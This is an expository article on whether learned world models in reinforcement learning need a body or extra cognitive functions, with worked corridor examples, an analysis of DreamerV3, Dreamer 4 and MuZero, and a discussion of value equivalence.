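# Do learned world models in reinforcement learning need a body and many cognitive functions?

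## World models, bodies and cognitive functions: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some of these programs also learn a world model, an internal predictor of what their actions will lead to. They use it to compare actions in advance or to practise without performing the real task. Researchers disagree about what else such a program needs, with some holding that it needs a body and others that it needs several other capacities of a mind, such as memory, curiosity and a way of checking itself. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because "world model", "embodiment" and "need" each have several meanings in the literature, and a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

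### Learning from reward

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent is trained to maximize total reward over time, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one.

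Murphy (2024) works through a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can move up or down a corridor of three cells, top, middle and bottom, with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, the upper exit gives no reward, and either exit ends the game.

The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down is worth 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell. Moving up from the middle cell is worth only 0.729, since the agent must then come back. An agent that always picks the action of highest value therefore walks straight to the reward. This would not be guaranteed if $\gamma$ were 0 or 1, because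 both moves from the middle cell would then have the same value: 0 when $\gamma = 0$, since only the next step counts, and 1 when $\gamma = 1$, since the reward is still there after any detour.

The agent does not start with these values. A model-free agent learns them, or learns a policy directly, from experience alone. In the standard method, Q-learning, the agent corrects its estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ after every step:

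$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the agent's new situation, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\eta$ is 1, and the agent walks straight down from the top cell. Only the last move earns a reward, so only the bottom cell gets its correct value. A second walk corrects the middle cell and a third corrects the top one, so the agent needs nine real steps to learn a corridor of three cells.

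A model-based agent can learn all three values in three moves. On its first walk it records where each move led and the reward it received, then calculates the values from those records without moving again. A model-free agent that stores its past steps in a replay buffer and goes over them repeatedly would catch up in such a simple case, but a model also lets an agent chain moves into sequences it has never performed. After one walk, though, the model contains no information about moving up, because the agent has never tried it.

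The difference in data can be enormous on real tasks. Murphy notes that Rainbow, a model-free method, uses millions of frames of Atari video games, equivalent to many days of play, to reach scores that people reach in minutes. OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block in the hand's fingers.

### What a world model is and what it is for

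The idea of a world model is older than machine learning. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by imitation, with the organism carrying in its head a "'small-scale model' of external reality and of its own possible actions" and trying out alternatives there first. He compared this with the way engineers designed the liner Queen Mary with the help of a model in a tank, which was cheaper, faster and more convenient than testing a full-size ship. The model does not have to look like the thing it represents. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, resembled the sea only in how its output rose and fell. Craik also recognized that a model must fail somewhere because it differs from its original.

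In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned predictor of what the agent will observe, and often what reward it will get, after each possible action. Many authors use the term more broadly. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) applies it to any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a model to capture how things change under actions, which excludes systems that merely generate plausible video. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), adds that the model must be able to run for many steps on its own predictions and that something must use the results, though it need not be a perfect simulator. The strict usage is more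 helpful here because, if every competent policy contained a world model by definition, the question of whether agents need one would be settled without any experiments.

The words "under actions" matter because a model can predict its training data without learning what actions do. Suppose a model learns the corridor only from recordings of an expert who always walks down. It can predict every recorded step perfectly by the rule "the next cell is one further down", without using the action, and it will then predict the same thing for an agent that moves up. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how, when the recorded actions vary little, a model can fit the data by predicting the behaviour instead of the effect of the action.

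This draws on an old distinction between observing an event and causing it. Observing people who take aspirin shows that it tends to accompany headaches, while taking one for a headache and waiting to see whether the pain goes shows what aspirin does. An agent needs this second kind of knowledge to choose between actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates it with a similar aspirin question.

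An agent can use a world model in two ways. In planning, it uses the model to predict and compare the outcomes of several courses of action before it moves. From the middle cell, it might compare "down, down" with "up, up", take the first step of the better sequence, look at where it has arrived, and plan again. In imagination training, which the Dreamer agents use, the agent generates practice sequences inside the model and improves its policy on them, so that it can then act without planning. Planning makes each choice slower, but, as Murphy points out, the agent can learn its model without any reward and then use it for whatever reward comes along. If the reward moves to the upper exit, a planner that has a complete model of the corridor and learns of the change turns round at once, while a policy that has learned to walk down needs new training. Both uses have the weakness that Craik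 described. If the policy reaches situations for which the agent has no data, the predictions there are unreliable and the policy can learn the wrong thing.

### Three things called embodiment

Authors may call an agent embodied in any of three senses. Interaction is a closed loop in which the agent's outputs change its later inputs. Virtual embodiment is control of a simulated body that has a place and a viewpoint in a simulated space. Physical embodiment is control of a real body with sensors and motors.

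| System | Interaction | Virtual embodiment | Physical embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video predictor that learns from recordings | no | no | no |
| Chess program | yes | no | no |
| Minecraft player | yes | yes | no |
| Robot arm | yes | no | yes |

Whether an agent that plays Minecraft has a body depends on the definition of embodiment. *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, presents an agent that plays three-dimensional video games as a person does, using the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. Its developers tested it on 50 Minecraft tasks, among others. They call it embodied, meaning that it can take actions that change the environment and learn from the consequences. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and by that definition the same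 agent is not embodied. They argue that intelligence does not require embodiment, provided the agent's internal symbols are tied to things outside it.

Neither definition is wrong, but they support very different conclusions. Read literally, the definition in *SIMA 2* requires only interaction, so it also covers a chess program that learns from its own games, although the paper applies it to three-dimensional worlds. Zhu uses "embodiment" even more broadly, counting a digital agent's interfaces and tools. Evidence that agents must act in order to learn therefore shows that they need interaction, but not whether they need bodies. A program that masters Minecraft from a server shows that the game does not require motors and sensors. Determining whether the program's simulated body helped would require comparing it with an agent that lacks one.

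### The list of functions

A cognitive function is a kind of work that a mind does. *Human Cognition in Machines* (Rupprecht, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on world models by cognitive function. It takes six functions from Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, and adds a seventh, meta-cognition. The middle column of the table below paraphrases the paper's descriptions of them.

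| Function | Meaning for a world model | Example in a game-playing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | keeping a representation of the world from step to step | holding on to where a door was after turning away |
| Perception | encoding what the senses deliver | turning screen pixels into a compact description |
| Language | encoding meaning in words and symbols | following a written instruction |
| Reasoning | predicting states of the world | working out where a falling block will land |
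| Imagination | reasoning about hypothetical cases | practising on invented sequences |
| Motivation | how or why the reasoning occurs | a reward for finding iron |
| Meta-cognition | monitoring, evaluating and controlling oneself | detecting that predictions have become unreliable |

Rupprecht and colleagues openly use these terms in a modest sense. A machine with "memory" keeps information over time, but need have nothing like human recollection. If reasoning means predicting states of the world, every world model reasons by definition. If a reward signal is enough for motivation, every reinforcement learning agent is motivated. The more interesting candidates are more demanding versions of these functions. Curiosity, usually called intrinsic motivation, belongs under motivation, as a reward that the agent generates for itself, for instance for surprise, with no outside task. Planning is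 not listed separately and falls between reasoning and imagination. Rupprecht and colleagues consider motivation, especially intrinsic motivation, and meta-cognition the two most neglected functions.

An agent can perform a function without having a component for it. A common way to give an agent memory is to make its policy a recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its output back into itself at the next step. The feedback comes to carry a summary of the past, so the agent can remember without a memory module separate from the policy. Prediction can also happen without its own component. Oh contrasts explicit world models, which an agent can query directly to simulate the future, with implicit ones, in which predictive structure sits inside the agent's representations or policy and cannot be run separately. So "the agent needs memory" and "the agent needs a memory module" are different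 claims. If removing a module lowers the score, that is evidence that this particular design needs the module. Another design might perform the same function elsewhere in the network.

### What "need" can mean

The strongest claim is strict necessity, which means that no agent could succeed without the function or the body. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and some such claims can be proved without an experiment. Suppose a sign at the entrance of a maze shows which way to turn at a later junction, and the sign is reset at random before each game. Memory is strictly necessary in this maze because the sign is out of view at the junction, where an agent whose policy depends only on its present observation can do no better than guess.

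Practical necessity is a weaker claim than strict necessity. Something is practically necessary if no agent could succeed without it given realistic amounts of data and computing power. For example, the robot hand could in principle practice for a hundred years, but nobody can wait that long, so a method that needs that much practice must use some substitute for real experience, either a simulator that engineers write or a model that the agent learns. Claims of practical necessity can also become false as computing gets cheaper or methods improve. Ma and Narayanan rely on this distinction. They hold that physical intuition could in theory come from images and sound alone, but concede that a body may be the only tractable way to get it. They therefore deny that a body is strictly necessary, and come close to granting that it is practically necessary, at least for physical intuition.

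People often say "need" when they mean only that something helps. A world model helps in the corridor, where it saves six steps out of nine, but the corridor can be solved without one.

All three claims also depend on what counts as success. An agent can score highly on the task it trained on and still fail when something changes. In the corridor, the policy "always go down" succeeds every time until the reward moves to the upper exit, and then it earns nothing. Some changes are harder to handle than others. *SIMA 2* starts every test from saved game positions that were absent from the training data, but maps, menus and items mostly stay the same. It reports a harder test in games the agent has never played, with new visuals, menus and rules. An opponent who searches for weaknesses is a harder test still. Murphy cites work in which people beat Go programs of supposedly superhuman strength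 by exploiting flaws in their play. A function that adds nothing to the training score may be what lets an agent succeed after a change, so success on the training task and success after a change need separate tests.

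## How an agent learns inside its own predictions: the Dreamer agents

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement learning agents that practise mainly inside a learned world model. Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed it over several generations at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The first generation could handle only continuous controls, such as the joints of a simulated robot, and the second exceeded human scores on Atari games. DreamerV3, the third, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from its own play, without human examples. Dreamer 4 found them after learning only from recordings of people playing, and did not act in the real game until its developers tested it. Neither agent had a physical body in Minecraft, and both lack several of the functions described above. They give a first idea of how much an agent can achieve with little more than prediction and practice,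 but any assessment must also account for what people supplied, such as the recordings.

### The world model of DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent made of three neural networks that are trained at the same time. The world model predicts the outcomes of actions. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of a situation, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now. As the agent plays, its experience goes into a replay buffer, and all three networks learn from that experience.

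The world model makes its predictions on a latent state with two parts. One part, $h_t$, is deterministic and serves as the agent's memory: a recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and the last action. The other part, $z_t$, is random and describes what the current observation $x_t$ adds. It is a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. In the version that *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds on, there are 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Three components produce the latent state:

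$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The first is the recurrent network. The encoder, $q$, computes $z_t$ from the observation. The dynamics predictor, $p$, predicts $z_t$ from the memory $h_t$ alone, before the observation arrives. Other small networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A decoder reconstructs the observation.

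The random part is there because memory often doesn't determine what comes next. When the agent walks round a hill in a new Minecraft world, it may find a forest or a lake. The dynamics predictor assigns a probability to each, and the model samples one, so different imagined walks can lead to different places.

Training minimizes a sum of three losses, $\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$, where

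$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\ \|\ \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

The prediction loss is small when the latent state contains enough information to recover the observation, the reward and the flag. Its reconstruction term shapes the latent state most, although *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) presents a variant that works without reconstructing images.

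The other two losses compare the encoder's output with the prediction made from memory. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose $z_t$ were a single variable and the encoder, given the image, assigned one value a probability of 1. If the predictor had given that value a probability of one half, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69. With a probability of one tenth, it would be 2.3. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that one side is held fixed during the update. The dynamics loss therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and the representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, makes the encoder's output easier to predict.

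An encoder could make $z_t$ perfectly predictable by producing the same value for every image, but $z_t$ would then be useless. The maximum in the formulas guards against this. When the divergence is below 1, the two losses no longer affect training, and only the prediction loss shapes what the latent state contains.

### Practice on imagined sequences

To practise, the agent picks a moment from the replay buffer and computes its latent state from the real observations. It gets no observations after that. The actor picks an action, the recurrent network computes the next $h$, and the dynamics predictor's output replaces the encoder's. The model then predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. This cycle repeats for 15 steps. It doesn't need the decoder, because the actor and the critic work directly on latent states.

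Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second for this agent, so an imagined sequence of fifteen steps covers three quarters of a second of play. That is too short to include both cutting down a tree and getting the diamond that the wood eventually makes possible. The critic has to estimate the rewards that come after the sequence ends.

The agent combines imagined rewards with the critic's estimates in a quantity called the $\lambda$-return, which it calculates backwards from the last imagined state:

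$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big) \qquad R_T^\lambda = v(s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ stands for $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, $v$ is the critic's estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the imagined sequence gets relative to the critic. The first preprint of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use this form. Later versions of the paper print $v_t$ in place of the value of the next state.

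The corridor from the previous section makes a convenient example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the correct values from top to bottom were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the critic is only half trained and puts the middle cell at 0.5 and the bottom cell at 0.8. The agent imagines starting at the top and moving down three times, which takes it out of the exit. With DreamerV3's own $\lambda$ of 0.95, the returns are:

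$$R_3 = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$$

$$R_2 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 1) = 0.891$$

$$R_1 = 0 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.891) \approx 0.784$$

In the first line, $c_3$ is 0 because the game ends with that reward. One imagined walk has produced nearly correct targets for all three cells, whereas Q-learning needed three real walks. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent would rely on the critic's estimate for the next cell, and the targets for the middle and top cells would be only 0.72 and 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$, the targets would be exactly right in this case, but in a less predictable environment they would include all the random variation of a single imagined sequence.

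If the sequence ended after two moves, in the bottom cell, the critic's estimate of 0.8 would replace the later rewards, and the returns would be 0.72 for the middle cell and about 0.64 for the top. The error in the critic's estimate would carry back to both returns. An error in the world model would also distort the returns. If the model wrongly predicted a reward at the upper exit, the agent would learn to walk up. DreamerV3 would then walk up in the real corridor, get no reward, and store that experience in its replay buffer.

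The critic learns to predict these returns. It also learns, with less weight, from the rewards actually recorded in the replay buffer. The actor learns from the difference between the return and what the critic expected, scaled as

$$\frac{R_t^\lambda - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}$$

where $S$ is the spread between the low and the high returns in recent practice. If the critic had put the top cell at 0.4, the imagined walk would beat its estimate by 0.38, and the update would make "down" more likely there. A small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied stops the actor from settling too early. The division by $S$ shrinks large returns to a standard size but leaves small ones alone, since magnifying tiny differences would mostly magnify noise and drown out the bonus.

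When DreamerV3 plays, it samples actions from the actor and does no planning. It uses its predictions of the future only during training.

### One set of settings for more than 150 tasks

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need an expert to adjust their settings for each new kind of task. Much of the work on DreamerV3 went into avoiding this. For instance, rewards may be 1 in one game and 10,000 in another, so the networks that predict rewards and values use a compressed scale, $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, on which 1 becomes 0.7 and 10,000 becomes 9.2.

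Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on over 150 tasks in eight groups, from Atari games and mazes to simulated robots. It beat PPO, a standard model-free algorithm also run with fixed settings, in every group, and generally matched or beat methods that specialists had tuned for one group. On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two strong model-free agents did after a billion.

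Despite the "one configuration", the developers chose how often to reuse each stored step to suit each benchmark's data budget. They also trained a separate agent for every task, so only the algorithm is general. The average scores also hide failures on individual tasks. In a score table in the 2024 revision of the preprint by Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 scores 0 on the Atari game Pitfall, where a human player gets 6,464. On Alien, it scores 10,977, compared with 56,835 for MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model while it plays.

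### The first diamonds

Minecraft starts every game in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone to make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron to make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Earlier agents had succeeded only with human examples or a sequence of lessons designed for the task.

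All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. None of the three model-free algorithms in the comparison found a diamond. In the first preprint, only 24 of 40 DreamerV3 runs had succeeded.

Although the agent obtained a diamond in every training run, it rarely did so in any given episode. Hafner and colleagues report that at the end of training it obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. Its average score was 9.1, with one point for each of 12 milestones, the last being the diamond. The best of the model-free algorithms averaged 7.1.

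The agent learned "from scratch" but also had a good deal of help, most importantly from milestones that people chose. It received a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, ending with the diamond. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so at the start of the game, a reward 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away has less than $10^{-31}$ of its full value. If the diamond had been the only reward, it would have had practically no influence on the agent's first actions. The intermediate points shortened the gaps between rewards.

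The developers also made blocks break faster, because an untrained agent picking randomly among 25 actions would almost never hold the mouse button for the hundreds of steps that some blocks require in the ordinary game. The agent could also craft items with a single action instead of moving them around in a menu. Besides the image, it received its inventory, health and hunger, and a record of what it had already collected in that game.

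### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

DreamerV3 had to play the real game badly for a long time before it played well. This is harmless in Minecraft but can be slow and dangerous with a robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore asked whether an agent could learn to get diamonds without practicing in the game. They used 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players for an earlier project, including the players' mouse movements and key presses.

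Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because the older design fits only narrow environments well. Its first component, the tokenizer, compresses each video frame from about 700,000 colour values to about 8,000 numbers. The tokenizer learns by reconstructing frames after up to 90% of their patches have been removed.

The second component, the dynamics model, predicts the compressed form of the next frame from the preceding frames and actions. It does so by removing noise. During training it receives a mixture

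$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau z_1$$

of pure noise $z_0$ and the real compressed frame $z_1$, and has to recover $z_1$. At $\tau = 0.9$ the frame is nearly clean and the job is easy, while at $\tau = 0$ there is only noise, and the model must rely on the past frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and cleans it up step by step.

Models of this type often need 64 or more such steps per frame, which is too slow for practice on a large scale. Dreamer 4 needs only four because it also learns to take large steps, by training one large step to end where two steps of half the size would have ended. It outputs the clean frame directly, whereas many similar models output the direction from noise to frame. This matters because small errors in one frame become part of the input for the next. The full design scored 57 on a measure of how far generated videos differ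 from real ones, and predicting directions instead raised the score to 124.

Training has three phases. First, the tokenizer and the dynamics model learn from the recordings to predict video. Second, the developers add a policy, which learns to imitate the players, and a reward predictor. Both receive one of 20 tasks as input, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft sticks". Third, the agent practises inside the model. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded situation, and the policy learns from $\lambda$-returns much as in DreamerV3, except that only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate matters. In the corridor example, the excess of 0.38 would count the same as one of 0.01. The dynamics model stays fixed during this phase, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy it started from.

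The developers block information about the task from reaching the dynamics model's predictions, so that the agent can influence the imagined future only through its actions. Otherwise, the model might learn that the task "mine a diamond" tends to come with diamonds, and predict one whatever the agent did. They also train the model on ordinary stretches of play, because training it on a selection of successful ones would make it too optimistic.

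### What imagination adds to imitation

The developers then tested the agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. Blocks broke at normal speed, and the agent saw only the screen and used only a mouse and keyboard. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. All four agents learned from the same recordings of paid players. The second started from Gemma 3, which Google had trained on large amounts of text and images. The third is Dreamer 4 after its second phase, before any practice in imagination.

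| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, from Gemma 3 | Imitation, from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

The often-quoted gap for the iron pickaxe, 29% against 11%, reflects two differences, since Dreamer 4 both started from another network and practised in imagination. The last two columns differ only in this practice, which raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29%. Practice made almost no difference on the early items, where imitation was already close to its limit. It also cut the average time to the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13.3.

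The larger gain came before any practice. An agent that learned to imitate from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while one built on the world model did so in 16.9%. Learning to predict video apparently gave the network a representation of the scene that was more useful for acting than what Gemma 3 had learned from far more data. So a world model can help an agent by giving it a good description of the situation as well as a place to practise, and in this experiment the description helped at least as much.

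The diamonds are weaker evidence. Dreamer 4 obtained them in 0.7% of episodes, or seven out of 1,000, while the imitation agent obtained none. If the two agents were equally good, all seven successes would go to Dreamer 4 by chance about once in 128 times, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The claim that Dreamer 4 was first also applies only to agents that learn without playing the game. OpenAI's earlier agent had obtained diamonds after imitation on 270,000 hours of web video and 194,000 hours of its own play. The version tested here, which did not train on its own play, never made even a wooden pickaxe.

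Dreamer 4's 0.7% and DreamerV3's 0.4% were achieved under different conditions, so the difference doesn't show progress on the same test. Dreamer 4 had twice as long per game and thousands of hours of human examples, while DreamerV3 had faster mining, simpler crafting and a direct view of its inventory.

### A person inside the model

An agent's score is only indirect evidence about its world model, so Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the model. The player saw only generated frames and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall three blocks square or riding a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, five in the large version of Oasis, which was the best earlier Minecraft model in the comparison, and none in Lucid-v1.

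After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had never built. People who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so this was a reasonable guess from the recordings, but it badly predicted the effects of the player's actions. An agent that practised in such a model could learn to expect walls to appear without anyone building them. Dreamer 4's model mostly avoided this mistake and generated 21 frames per second on one processor, fast enough for live play. It still got inventories wrong, with items that were unclear or changed over time, and it could draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play. The sixteen tasks, chosen by the developers, are also a small sample of a very large game.

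### What the agents have and what people supply

The University of Toronto thesis *Embodied Intelligence Through World Models* describes algorithms of this kind as a step towards reverse-engineering human cognitive abilities. The two agents in Minecraft have only a few of the cognitive functions that humans have, and people perform several of the missing ones for them.

| Function | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
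|---|---|---|
| Perception | learned from images, with inventory and health supplied | learned from images |
| Memory | recurrent state, with a supplied record of items collected | last 9.6 seconds of play |
| Prediction and imagination | learned | learned |
| Planning while acting | none | none, but people supply the order of subtasks |
| Motivation | rewards that people set for 12 items | rewards that people set for 20 tasks |
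| Finding new experience | own play, with some randomness | none: people supply recordings |
| Language | none | none: each task is a code |
| Self-monitoring | none | none |

Neither agent has curiosity. DreamerV3 gets a bonus for varied actions, which makes it try things but does not direct it towards what it has yet to learn. Dreamer 4 does not need to explore because the paid players had already done so, but its model lacks whatever they never did. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 also cannot check a doubtful prediction against the game during training.

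The lack of self-monitoring matters most when the environment changes. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* added a measure of uncertainty to DreamerV3 and three related agents. In a maze with altered rooms, this measure flagged the changes, while plain DreamerV3 gave no warning.

Neither agent uses language, but imagination training can also work in a text environment. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Ding (2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how environments in seven domains respond to an agent's actions. Agents that practised inside these predictions, without images or a simulated body, improved more than agents that trained only in the real environments.

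The most substantial help people gave Dreamer 4 was its plan. During the test it followed a written list of 25 instructions, which begins with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks and ends with mining diamonds. Without any task input, the imitation agent built on the world model saw its success rate for the iron pickaxe fall from 16.9% to 0.1%, a larger loss than leaving out imagination training would cause. So the agent needs long jobs broken into parts, at least in practice, and has not learned to do this for itself. Hafner and colleagues list the automatic discovery of goals as future work. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does part of this. One model proposes nearby states that the agent could reach, and a second finds the actions to get there. On long navigation and manipulation tasks, the agent performed 135%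 better than planning with a single world model.

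## What the model has to represent, and when the agent has to plan

DreamerV3 learns its latent state largely by reconstructing the images it receives, but its policy never uses the reconstructions. It also acts without planning ahead. This raises the questions of whether a world model has to capture the whole scene or only part of it, and whether an agent with a well-trained policy gains anything from planning. MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, instead predicts no images and plans before every move.

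### Redrawing what the agent sees

For images, the reconstruction term in DreamerV3's prediction loss, $-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, reduces to the squared error summed over all pixels. Every pixel has equal weight, so an object affects the loss in proportion to its size in the image, regardless of its importance to the task.

Suppose an agent has to reach a white target that covers four pixels of a dark 64 by 64 pixel image. One model draws the background perfectly but leaves out the target. Four pixels are then wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 4/4096, or about 0.001. Another model draws the target correctly but gets each background pixel wrong by 0.05, for an error of about 0.0025. The first model has the lower error, but it is useless for reaching the target.

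This happens in practice. *FOCUS*, which models each object in a robot's workspace separately, compared its images with Dreamer's and reports that Dreamer often drew small, low-contrast objects as vague clouds. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) made the problem worse on purpose by shrinking the objects that matter in five simulated control tasks, for instance a ball to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. Their agent, which does not reconstruct images, did much better on these tasks than the agents they compared it with.

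The best evidence for reconstruction comes from an experiment on DreamerV3. Each loss changes a network's weights through a signal called a gradient. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. A likely reason is that reconstruction provides more information to learn from. A small colour image supplies about 12,000 numbers at every step, while the reward is a single number and usually zero.

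The experiment shows that DreamerV3 needs a richer signal than reward, but not that the signal has to be reconstruction. Morihira and colleagues replaced only DreamerV3's reconstruction loss. The resulting agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and trained 1.59 times as fast as their own version of DreamerV3.

### Predicting only reward and value

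*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in all three board games with a model it had learned for itself. The model turns an observation into a latent state. From a latent state and an action it predicts the next latent state and the reward, and from each latent state it also predicts a value and a policy. During training it runs forward for $K$ steps along actions that the agent really took, and the loss compares its predictions with what happened:

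$$\mathcal L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\,\ell^r(\hat r_k,\, r_{t+k}) + \ell^v(\hat v_k,\, G_{t+k}) + \ell^p(\hat \pi_k,\, \pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k})\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the real reward, $G$ is the sum of the next few real rewards plus an estimate of what follows, and $\pi^{\text{search}}$ is how often the agent's search chose each action. This loss doesn't require the model to represent details that don't affect reward, value or choice of action, such as a moving background.

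Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when leaving things out is harmless. Agents that calculate values do so by repeating one step, the Bellman update. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the update is

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb E\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,]$$

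where the average runs over the actions the policy may take and the states they may lead to. A model $\tilde m$ has an update of its own, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, based on its own predictions. It is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

$$\mathcal T_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal V$$

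Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, both rooms are worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The true update gives the door a value of $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.9$. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time, but it also gives the door a value of 0.9, so an agent that plans with it loses no value.

Suppose the reward changes so that the red room is worth 0 and the blue room is still worth 1. The door is worth 0.45, but the model values it at 0, so the agent will walk past it. A purely value-based model can fail this way because it can discard information that doesn't matter for the present reward but matters for the next one. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding a policy or function to the two sets either shrinks the group of acceptable models or leaves it unchanged. With finitely many states and actions, one policy per action and as many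 independent functions as there are states are enough to rule out every model except the true one. How much a model must represent therefore depends on how many different tasks and ways of behaving the agent will have to evaluate.

### Predicting the next latent state

A third approach is to predict a compact description of the next observation instead of the observation itself. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which, as *World Models* recounts, Yann LeCun put forward as part of a design for autonomous intelligence. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which can plan for robots, belongs to the same line of work. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, uses a particularly simple version of the loss, which Murphy gives as

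$$\mathcal L_{\text{self}} = \big(z_{t+1} - M(z_t, a_t)\big)^2$$

where $M$ is the model's prediction of the next latent state.

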